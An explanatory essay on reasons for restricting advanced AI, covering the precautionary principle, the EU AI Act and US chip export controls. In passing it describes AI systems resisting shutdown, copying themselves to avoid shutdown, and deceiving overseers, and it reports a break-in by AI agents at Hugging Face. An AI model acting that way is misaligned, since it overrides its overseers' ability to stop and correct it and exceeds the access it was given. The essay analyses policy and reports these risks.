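# Reasons for Restricting Advanced AI: Alignment, Rights, National Security and Control of AGI

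## What precautionary governance means and four reasons given for it

Precautionary governance means restricting a technology before anyone has proved that it will cause the harm people fear. European governments took this approach to genetically modified food, and lawmakers, companies and campaigners now propose it for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them want to limit how public offices use AI to judge people. Others want to keep advanced chips away from rival states, or to halt work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and on superintelligence, which would far exceed them. People can propose much the same restriction for quite different reasons, and the reason affects whom the restriction protects, when it begins to apply and what would have to happen before anyone lifted it.

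The case for acting early starts from a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. While a technology is young, governments can change its course easily but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, industries depend on it and change has become expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge's observation that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, to generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

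*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can keep their rules flexible and revise them as they learn, or they can try to predict early what the technology will do. Collingridge favoured trial and error, with small steps and designs that engineers can still alter. That is good advice where people can survive the first error and learn from it, and much of the disagreement over advanced AI is about whether they could. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) leans towards prediction. It counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harms, and it warns that some harms may be irreversible. It also points out that early choices create lasting path dependencies. This applies to rules as well as designs, so a hasty restriction can also become hard to reverse.

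### Weak and strong precaution

Acting under such uncertainty is usually called the precautionary principle. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) traces it to German environmental policy of the mid-1970s. It later spread through environmental treaties and declarations. Part of its appeal comes from cases such as asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators disregarded early warnings because nobody had proved the link to lung disease, and by the time proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

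Governments adopted the standard weak form of the precautionary principle in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). They agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under this wording, a government may still decline to act because the damage would be slight or the measure would cost too much.

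The strong form goes back at least to 1982, when the United Nations adopted a World Charter for Nature. The charter, which Sunstein quotes, says activities should not go ahead while people do not fully understand their possible harmful effects. A widely cited later version dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting and published the agreed statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement calls for precaution against any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The participants added that the process of applying the principle must be open and democratic and must examine the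 full range of alternatives, including no action.

The weak form of the precautionary principle allows a government to restrict an AI model without first proving it dangerous. The strong form requires the developer to show that the model is safe. How strict this requirement is depends on what evidence is considered sufficient, a point Sunstein makes about the burden of proof in general. No developer could prove that a model will never harm anyone.

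Many versions fall between these two. The law professor Richard Stewart, whose scheme Sunstein reports, distinguishes four. In the mildest, uncertainty does not rule out regulation. In the second, regulators add a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third requires those who run an uncertain but potentially very harmful activity to use the best available technology, and the fourth prohibits the activity. Both exempt those who show that there is no appreciable risk. Sunstein adds a version that requires only disclosure. A law that makes AI developers publish their safety tests is precautionary in this sense. A ban on superintelligence is also precautionary, but far more drastic.

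### The objection that restriction also carries risks

Sunstein rejects the strong form of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a principle that forbids any step with a possible risk forbids every step, including doing nothing. Halting an AI model that would have sped up the search for new drugs leaves some patients untreated. A country that halts alone may let a rival with weaker safeguards take the lead. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They give more weight to losses than to missed gains, and they focus on dangers that come easily to mind while neglecting others.

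The philosopher Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, presents this criticism as a dilemma in which critics hold that the weak form is true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions, and that the strong form is incoherent. The charge of triviality is the less convincing of the two, because even an obvious principle is worth stating if many people reject it. Sunstein himself cites a 1998 survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure the problem was real.

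Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, objected to the precautionary principle and proposed a rival, the proactionary principle. He starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate, counts the opportunities a restriction destroys among its harms, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the restriction. The disagreement has carried over to AI, where some interest groups champion precaution and others a principle of innovation, as Kaivanto (2025) observes in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*. Leaving the matter to the market also has a weakness, according to *Radical Optionality*, because competing companies have to move quickly and may spend too little on safety, while the gravest risks fall largely on people outside the transaction.

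Defenders of precaution have mostly answered Sunstein by narrowing the principle. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner confined it to catastrophes. His version relies on maximin, a decision rule that selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024) repeats Gardiner's illustration in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds should take B. Gardiner would apply the rule only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the decision-makers care little about the gains they give up, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threat is realistic.

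The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AI because, Sunstein writes, eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary benefits in money, health and safety. Steel raises a different objection. If a precaution is sure to work and has almost no drawbacks, almost any decision rule recommends it, so appealing to precaution adds little. An article in Lawfare, an outlet for legal and security analysis, nonetheless calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants a maximin strategy. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single rule captures what careful people do.

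Sunstein's advice is more useful than the maximin rule. He asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what one gives up by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology would at best bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst lose $10 million. Maximin favours a ban, which looks absurd. If the worst case were human extinction instead, a ban would no longer look absurd, even though we would know no more about the odds.

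The risk of irreversible harm is a separate reason for precaution, and it applies even to people who are not especially averse to risk. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that decision-makers who are uncertain, expect to learn more and face a step they cannot undo should place extra value on keeping the choice open. A developer who waits a year can still publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, but nobody can recall the copies once they are published. Waiting has this advantage only if it can end, so supporters who defend a restriction as a way of keeping options open need to give it an exit condition, meaning something that must happen before the authorities lift it.

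Steel's answer is that precautions should be proportionate, which he defines by two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement. For example, the rule "if an activity might lead to irreversible harm, ban it" could be used to justify banning AGI research in one country. But if the ban might itself lead to irreversible harm, for instance by handing a lasting advantage to a hostile state, the same rule also forbids it. Supporters then have to require stronger evidence before the rule applies, or choose a milder measure. Steel's own example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which nobody can defend as a precaution if no version of the principle can consistently recommend a pre-emptive war.

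Official practice has moved in the same direction. In its 2000 guidelines, the European Commission asked for proportionate measures and for the costs and benefits of both action and inaction to be examined, an approach Sunstein finds largely sensible. Under the definition in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), precaution applies only when inaction carries a greater risk than proportionate preventive measures.

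There is also a historical argument for leaning towards caution. Steel reviewed cases that critics had called excessive precaution and found that in many of them governments had imposed no regulation, while in others the measure was as mild as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Damaging delay was more common than excessive precaution. This is a fair point about chemicals and pollution, but it is weaker evidence that excessive caution about AI would cost little, because a limit on training large AI models would cost much more than a label.

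### A break-even example

A little arithmetic shows where people who argue about a restriction actually disagree. Suppose that without the restriction there is a probability *p* of a loss *L*. The restriction costs *C* and cuts that probability by a fraction *r*. The expected loss falls from *pL* to *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, which saves *prL*. The restriction pays when the saving exceeds the cost:

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

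If a restriction costs $1 billion, the loss it guards against is $1 trillion, and it cuts the risk of that loss by a fifth, the threshold is 0.5%. A 1-in-200 chance of the loss is enough to justify the restriction, even though four-fifths of the risk remains. Small changes in the estimates can move the threshold a long way.

| Assumption | Restriction pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| *C* = 1, *L* = 1,000, *r* = 0.2 | 0.5% |
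| The restriction works a tenth as well (*r* = 0.02) | 5% |
| It costs twenty times as much (*C* = 20) | 10% |
| The loss is ten times as large (*L* = 10,000) | 0.05% |

People argue most about the probability. In his 2024 essay, Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. A break-even calculation makes this easier because it requires only a judgment about whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If experts place it between 1% and 5%, the restriction in the first row passes despite their disagreement. If their range runs from 0.1% to 10%, the calculation can't show whether the restriction passes. Sunstein concedes that the calculation also fails when the possible costs and benefits both range from zero to something immense.

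People can dispute the cost because most of it consists of forgone benefits, such as cures nobody finds. Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle also applies here, because the cost has to include any new danger the restriction creates. The reduction *r* depends on enforcement and on what other countries do. If a halt stops careful developers and passes their lead to careless ones, *r* is negative, and no probability is high enough to justify the restriction. People also disagree about whether the loss from extinction can be given a value at all and about how much future generations count.

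Two people could agree on all four numbers and still reach different conclusions. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that reasonable people differ in how much weight they give to worse outcomes. In her example, a student chooses between law school, with a 99% chance of a success worth 1, and music school, with a 10% chance of a success worth 10. Failure is worth nothing in either career. Multiplying value by probability gives 0.99 for law and 1 for music, so music is slightly better. A cautious student might instead multiply value by the square of the probability, which gives 0.98 for law and 0.1 for music. If a government applies this cautious weighting to the first row of the table, the threshold falls by about half, to 0.25%.

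Buchak argues that when policymakers choose for people whose attitudes to risk they do not know, they should assume those people are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. For this reason she favours strict climate policy, though she does not ignore its costs. The argument supports restricting AI less clearly if AI could also spare future people great harm, because a cautious policymaker must then give extra weight to the bad outcomes of going without it.

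### Frames and the four rationales

No country is cautious about everything. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, but less strict about mad cow disease. Which dangers a country takes seriously depends partly on how people frame them. To frame an issue is to present it as a particular problem with a particular cause and remedy. If a chatbot helps someone design a pathogen, a minister who calls this terrorism sees the user as the cause and will look for ways to keep such users out. A minister who calls the chatbot a defective product sees the company that released it as the cause and will want products tested before release.

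"Rationale" is a narrower term for the reason a text gives for a restriction. Four rationales recur in proposals to restrict advanced AI, and an invented legal clause for each shows how they differ.

The alignment rationale for restricting AI is that nobody can yet reliably make it pursue the aims its makers intend. A rule based on this rationale might read, "No developer may train a model more capable than today's until independent examiners can verify which aims it will pursue." The rationale applies even to well-meaning developers, because without the necessary science they could still build a dangerous model.

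Under the rights rationale, AI should be restricted because it can violate people's legal or moral rights. An example of such a restriction is "No public office may refuse a person housing on the strength of an AI system's score unless that person can learn the reasons and challenge them." The system may violate an applicant's rights even when it works exactly as its makers intended. The break-even calculation also fits this rationale badly, since someone who believes in a right need not accept that a large enough gain to others justifies violating it.

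The national security rationale is that adversaries could use AI, or the power they gain from it, against the state. For example, a rule might bar companies from selling chips that can train frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) to listed states without a licence. A government that reasons this way may consider the same AI dangerous in a rival's hands but useful in its own, so it can restrict the rival's progress while speeding up its own. Scholars use the word "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a security threat to justify exceptional measures.

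Finally, under the control rationale, AI should be restricted so that people keep the power to direct or stop it, whatever its aims, and so that no small group holds that power alone. A rule based on this rationale might be, "No company may run an AGI unless its staff can halt it at any moment and an elected body can order them to."

### Alignment, human control and who holds control

Alignment and control are separate problems, though writers on AI often treat them as one. Alignment concerns what a system aims at, and control concerns whether people can direct or stop it. An AI system with harmful aims, running on an isolated computer that its operators can switch off, is misaligned but under control. A system that pursues what its makers wanted, but that nobody can interrupt if they change their minds, is aligned but out of control. The two also require different evidence, because a shutdown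 drill can test whether operators can stop a system, but to learn its aims, examiners have to find out what it would do when nobody is watching.

A capable system whose aims conflict with its operators' wishes has a reason to stop them from switching it off, so a failure of alignment can become a loss of control. But proof that a system has the intended aims would address the alignment rationale without satisfying a supporter of control, because the intentions of a few developers may be bad or mistaken, and because the public may want the final say anyway.

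This is also why control has two senses. The first is human control over AGI, the ability of some person to direct or stop it, and engineers may be able to provide a reliable off switch. The second concerns which people have that ability, which is a matter for constitutions and courts. The invented clause covers the first with its halt by the company's staff and the second with its elected body. An AGI that obeyed its owner perfectly would meet the first demand but make the second more urgent, since the owner could use all its abilities against everyone else.

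In practice, texts combine these reasons. Under the basic norm in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), AI acting outside its authority must not do gross harm to human life, dignity or fundamental rights, or "evade legitimate human control". The first prohibition is based on rights and the second on control. The paper concedes that terms such as "harm" and "human control" are too abstract to apply mechanically, and calls for rules specific enough to check. Those rules would need a separate test for each reason, because a system could violate one prohibition without violating the other.

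### Five questions to put to any restriction

Philosophers who compare versions of the precautionary principle usually look for three elements, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains: a harm, some degree of uncertainty about it, and an action to prevent it. That is enough to compare two environmental treaties. It will not separate the rationales for restricting AI, which differ just as much over who is to blame and who needs protection. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* is a good warning here. It follows the familiar pattern of precaution, but the possible victims are AI systems themselves, whose moral status nobody can yet determine. Five questions catch such differences:

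1. What harm do the authors fear?
2. What or who causes it?
3. Whom do they want to protect?
4. What do they restrict, and what triggers the restriction?
5. What would end it?

The invented clauses give these answers.

| | Alignment | Rights | National security | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | AI pursues aims nobody intended | An applicant loses housing without reasons or appeal | An adversary gains power over the state | People cannot stop AGI, or a few people command it alone |
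| Cause | Gaps in the science | The office that relies on the score | A rival state | AGI that escapes direction, or owners who answer to nobody |
| Protected | Everyone | The applicant | The state and its people | The public, as the body that should decide |
| Restriction and trigger | No training of a model more capable than today's | No refusal based on a score without reasons and a challenge | No chip sales to a listed state without a licence | No running of an AGI without a halt and public authority over it |
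| End | Examiners can verify a model's aims | None: the duty is permanent | The state leaves the list | None while anyone runs an AGI |

The four rationales differ most in the last row. A scientific result could end the alignment restriction, and a change in foreign relations could end the one on chips. The other two clauses set standing conditions, like building codes, and are not meant to expire.

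## The EU AI Act and the protection of rights

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law that restricts AI to protect people's rights. It binds public bodies and companies that sell or use AI in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere. According to European Sources Online, the European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal on the text on 9 December 2023 and signed it on 13 June 2024. Most of the Act is meant to protect rights, but a chapter on the most capable models, absent from the European Commission's original 2021 proposal, draws on fears about alignment and control.

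Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is "to improve the functioning of the internal market" and promote trustworthy AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain a law's reasons but impose no duties, address rights more directly. According to Recital 28, the Act bans certain practices because they contradict human dignity, freedom and equality, along with rights such as privacy and non-discrimination.

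### The banned practices

The 2021 proposal contained four bans. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important part in safeguarding rights during the EU negotiations. The final Article 5 had eight bans, and legislators added two more in 2026. The recitals name the rights at stake for most of the bans. For the others, the kind of harm indicates which rights are at stake.

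| Banned practice | Rights chiefly at stake |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Autonomy and free choice |
| Exploiting age, disability or poverty to distort behaviour | Autonomy and equality |
| Social scoring that leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment | Dignity and non-discrimination |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from a personality profile alone | Presumption of innocence |
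| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | Privacy |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Privacy and non-discrimination |
| Using biometric data to infer race, beliefs or sexual orientation | Privacy and non-discrimination |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Private life and freedom of assembly |
| Making realistic sexual images of a person without consent (2026) | Dignity, integrity and private life |
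| Making child sexual abuse material (2026) | Dignity and the rights of the child |

The Act's bans differ in whether they require harm. Manipulation is illegal only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Scraping faces to build a database is illegal even if nobody suffers from it, because the collection itself violates privacy. The scraping ban is therefore the clearer example of restricting AI to protect rights, while the manipulation ban is closer to an ordinary precaution against probable injury.

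### How the high-risk tier works

Companies may sell "high-risk" systems, the tier below the banned ones, if they meet certain conditions. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These uses include selecting job applicants, assessing students, deciding on public benefits and helping the police. The first criterion is about safety, and the second is mostly about rights, since a hiring tool, for example, rarely injures anyone physically.

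A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage the software's risks, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and make human oversight possible. As with most Annex III uses, it assesses its own compliance. Providers of some Annex III systems can avoid the high-risk classification if they conclude that their system poses no significant risk, document that conclusion and register the system. This company cannot, because its software profiles people, and Annex III systems that profile people are always high-risk.

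Some duties fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it, but most private employers do not have to. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November 2026.

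### Models with systemic risk

The chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, applies based on a model's capability instead of its use. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a piece of text the model learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold.

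The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, and a company above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The threshold is precautionary because it applies before anyone has found a dangerous ability. It is also crude, and it does not account for discrimination, which can affect thousands of people even when a hiring model is small.

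Recital 110 lists the risks legislators feared, including major accidents, weapons, cyberattacks, bias, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The last phrase also appears in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the EU agreed on 1–2 November, five weeks before the deal on the Act. The recital attributes the concern to "international approaches", so legislators almost certainly took the phrase from the declaration.

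The recital omits the declaration's explanation that the most capable models are hard to predict because people do not fully understand them, as well as its warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The worst event the recital describes is a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community. But it lists bias and threats to human rights alongside loss of control, whereas the declaration mostly discusses rights separately from the particular dangers of frontier models. The recital also helps courts interpret binding duties, while the declaration restricts nothing.

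The shared phrase conflates alignment and control. Read literally, it covers only failures of control caused by a model having the wrong aims. Alignment is also a poor basis for a legal test, because, as a researcher quoted in the *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* by the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) noted, "key aspects of AI alignment remain under-defined".

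The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more precise. Independent experts drafted it as a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every systemic-risk model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception and self-replication as possible sources. Signatories must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and may not release a model that exceeds that level.

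The Code gives rights weaker protection. Signatories must consider whether a model could threaten fundamental rights on a large scale, but discrimination and surveillance are not among the four compulsory risks. The Code also has limited legal force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, notes that following such a code creates no presumption that a company complies with the Act, although companies may rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate.

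The Act therefore gives two sets of answers to the five questions.

| | Bans and high-risk rules | Rules for systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Discrimination, surveillance, manipulation and injury | Large accidents, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Cause | Companies and public bodies that sell or use AI | Highly capable models and people who misuse them |
| Protected | People whom AI judges, watches or manipulates | The public across the EU |
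| Restriction and trigger | A ban or safety duties, depending on the use | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports, above 10²⁵ FLOP or by designation |
| End | None, though the Commission reviews the lists | The Commission accepts that a model poses no systemic risk, or changes the threshold |

### Where rights yield to security

The Act does not cover military and national security uses of AI, although national security is usually cited in AI policy as a reason for restriction. Article 2(3) excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even by a private company. A social scoring system that would be illegal in a welfare office is therefore outside the Act if only an intelligence service uses it. Recital 24 justifies the military exclusion partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states.

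The national security exclusion in Article 2(3) of the AI Act is probably wider than EU case law allows. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that the national security exception covers only purely governmental activity. Once a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches, EU law applies and the court can review the state's actions. Article 2(3) does not make this distinction, and the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the article conflicts with law that ranks above the Act.

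The Act's national security exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for that purpose. If police also use an intelligence service's system, the Act applies to that use, so a supplier to both may need two versions. Data protection law still governs many systems that use data from private firms. But national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security, and campaigners fear that governments will extend the exclusion to border control. No one has yet tested the exclusion in court, so for now the Commission and national authorities decide how strictly to interpret it.

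The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, made a similar exception for national security in its Framework Convention on AI. Vogiatzoglou finds this especially hard to justify, because the same organisation's European Convention on Human Rights has no such general exclusion. The AI convention states that governments' other human rights obligations still apply. Someone wrongly targeted by a security service may therefore still have a claim under human rights law, but without the documents and logs that the AI Act would have required.

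The Act applies to police but gives them exceptions. They may use live biometric identification, such as facial recognition on a street camera, to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The member state must first pass a law allowing such use, and that law may be stricter than the Act.

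Before each police use of real-time biometric identification in public spaces, a judge or an independent authority must agree that it is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, police must stop and delete the data. A decision with adverse legal effects for a person may not rest solely on a match. These safeguards are real, but their strength depends on how often judges refuse requests, and the annual reports are the only source the Act requires from which outsiders could learn this.

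The ban covers only the use of live identification for law enforcement. It does not cover the sale of the equipment, and searches of recorded footage fall under the high-risk rules. Such limits are normal for qualified rights, because courts weigh privacy against safety case by case, but the Act does not require this weighing for intelligence services.

### Rights as product risks

Critics object that a law about markets is the wrong tool for protecting rights. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, supports this description. According to the guidance, only the bans on biometric identification, biometric categorisation and individual risk assessment for law enforcement rest on the EU's power over data protection,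 while all the others rest on its power to harmonise the internal market. Smuha points out that harmonisation can also work against rights because it stops member states from adding their own limits.

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and requires providers to reduce it until they judge what remains to be "acceptable". This approach is sensible for regulating lifts, but with a hiring tool the remaining risk may be discrimination against a few hundred applicants. The company that profits from the tool decides whether that risk is acceptable, and the applicants, whose right is at stake, have no part in the decision.

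Defenders of this approach point out that a right not to suffer discrimination is of little use to someone who cannot find out how a machine ranked her. The Act creates evidence of this in advance by requiring logs and documentation, which bodies that enforce equality law can obtain from the market authorities. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* also lists rights to complain and to receive an explanation of certain decisions. It lists fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, a kind of penalty that few human rights charters have.

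The reply shows that product rules can help enforce rights, but it does not show that they are enough. The Act gives victims no right to compensation, so they must still seek it under discrimination or data protection law. The criticism is strongest for the high-risk tier, where companies judge the risk themselves, and weakest for the bans, which leave little room for judgment.

### Could rights serve as safety constraints?

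The Act keeps rights and alignment in separate chapters. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) proposes joining them. People disagree about values, which is a problem for developers who want to align AI with human values. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore separate what a system should achieve from what it must never do, and use negative human rights to define what it must never do. Negative rights protect people from interference, such as killing, torture or theft, while positive rights entitle people to something, such as health care.

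A behaviour respects human rights if a chosen system of courts would judge that it does. Before acting, the AI estimates how likely each plan is to violate a right. It rejects plans whose estimated risk exceeds a very low threshold and penalises the rest. The threshold cannot be zero because almost every action carries some risk, so the system would never act. Developers could train the estimator on case law, human feedback and legal texts.

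Bajgar and Horenovsky set the penalty for a violation at *R*/*p*, where *R* is the most the system could earn from its task. They describe *p* as the probability with which the system should respect the right. The formula works only if *p* is instead the highest probability of a violation that anyone will tolerate. If a plan has a probability *q* of violating the right, its expected value is at most

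*R* − *q*(*R*/*p*) = *R*(1 − *q*/*p*)

This is negative whenever *q* exceeds *p*, so the system does better by doing nothing. If *R* is 100 and people will tolerate a risk of 1 in 10,000, the penalty is 1,000,000. A plan with a 1 in 5,000 risk then has an expected penalty of 200, which is more than it could earn. A plan with a 1 in 20,000 risk has an expected penalty of 50, so it is worthwhile if it earns more than that.

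The idea is attractive because most countries already accept the underlying rules in some form, and courts have long experience of applying vague principles to facts. But it does not remove the alignment problem. It works only if *q* is honest and accurate, and training can reward a system for finding plans that the estimator wrongly rates as safe. Bajgar and Horenovsky present their proposal as a partial contribution and a framing for technical work. As an illustration, they asked GPT-3, an early language model, about a recommender that steers users towards conspiracy theories, and it identified a violation of freedom of thought. They do not claim that GPT-3 could identify such violations reliably.

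The proposal also covers less than the Act because its constraints leave out positive rights, the kind mainly threatened when a welfare office uses AI to refuse someone a benefit. The constraints don't secure human control either. A model that copies itself to another server to avoid shutdown may violate nobody's right to life or liberty, but the Code of Practice warns about exactly this behaviour. Like the Act, Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal excludes military and other security uses, so rights would not constrain AI in the settings where states are most willing to override them.

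One of the 2026 bans, on sexual images made without consent, comes close to the proposal in practice. Most bans in Article 5 restrict what people may do with AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls them "red lines", a term that usually refers to boundaries AI systems themselves must not cross. The ban on sexual images also applies to the system itself. A provider whose image generator could foreseeably make such images must build in adequate safeguards, and the Digital Omnibus suggests training the model to refuse and filtering its output. This turns a right into a constraint on a model's behaviour. It is feasible because the forbidden output is easy to describe, unlike most violations of liberty or free thought.

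### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
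| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Legislators agreed to the delay because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, though the deadline was the previous August. As a result, the rules that deal with loss of control are now enforceable, while those that would protect job applicants or benefit claimants are a year away.

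The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes to it, have it withdrawn from the market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including the July break-in by OpenAI agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

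One weakness of the Act is the EU's limited capacity to enforce it. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. An open letter that Uuk describes points out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* also confirms that the Act exempts research and development before release, so the rules may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use, even though people could lose control of it inside the company.

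Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk rules even after the rules take effect. A company that first sells a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 can keep selling it indefinitely without meeting those rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

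## US chip controls, model review and the argument from national security

American rules on AI chips exist to protect national security, which the EU's AI Act exempts from its scope. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has required a licence to sell the most advanced computing chips to China. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, so a country that cannot get them will struggle to build one. In 2026 the US government also set up a scheme to examine American companies' models before release, again for security reasons.

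### How the stated reasons changed

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cites national security as the reason for restricting China's "access to advanced computing for its military modernization". It says China was using advanced computers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and jam signals. It also objects that China was using AI to watch its citizens "without regard for basic human rights", so the rule has a rights rationale alongside the main one.

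The rule is precautionary. The bureau cited existing military uses, but officials don't have to show that a particular shipment will reach the army. The bureau argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the arms industry, makes it hard to tell which goods have a military purpose. It also acted before taking public comments. When companies complained, it replied that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment, in a revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

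The revised rule also named AI models as a concern. The bureau said China hoped these models would help its armed forces overtake those of the United States and its allies. The bureau was now concerned about China's overall military position as well as particular weapons.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, went further than the other export rules. The bureau feared that AI would help people without expertise to make chemical or biological weapons, and it wanted to require licenses for exports to every country. It also quoted Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, which warned that "harmful outcomes could occur even without malicious intent" if systems lack sufficient protections. That warning is the closest the export rules come to an alignment rationale, but the bureau still responded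 by controlling who could have the technology.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and in January 2026 it relaxed the older controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows officials to review exports of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China case by case, instead of presuming denial. The bureau justified the change by citing "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", without mentioning surveillance or human rights.

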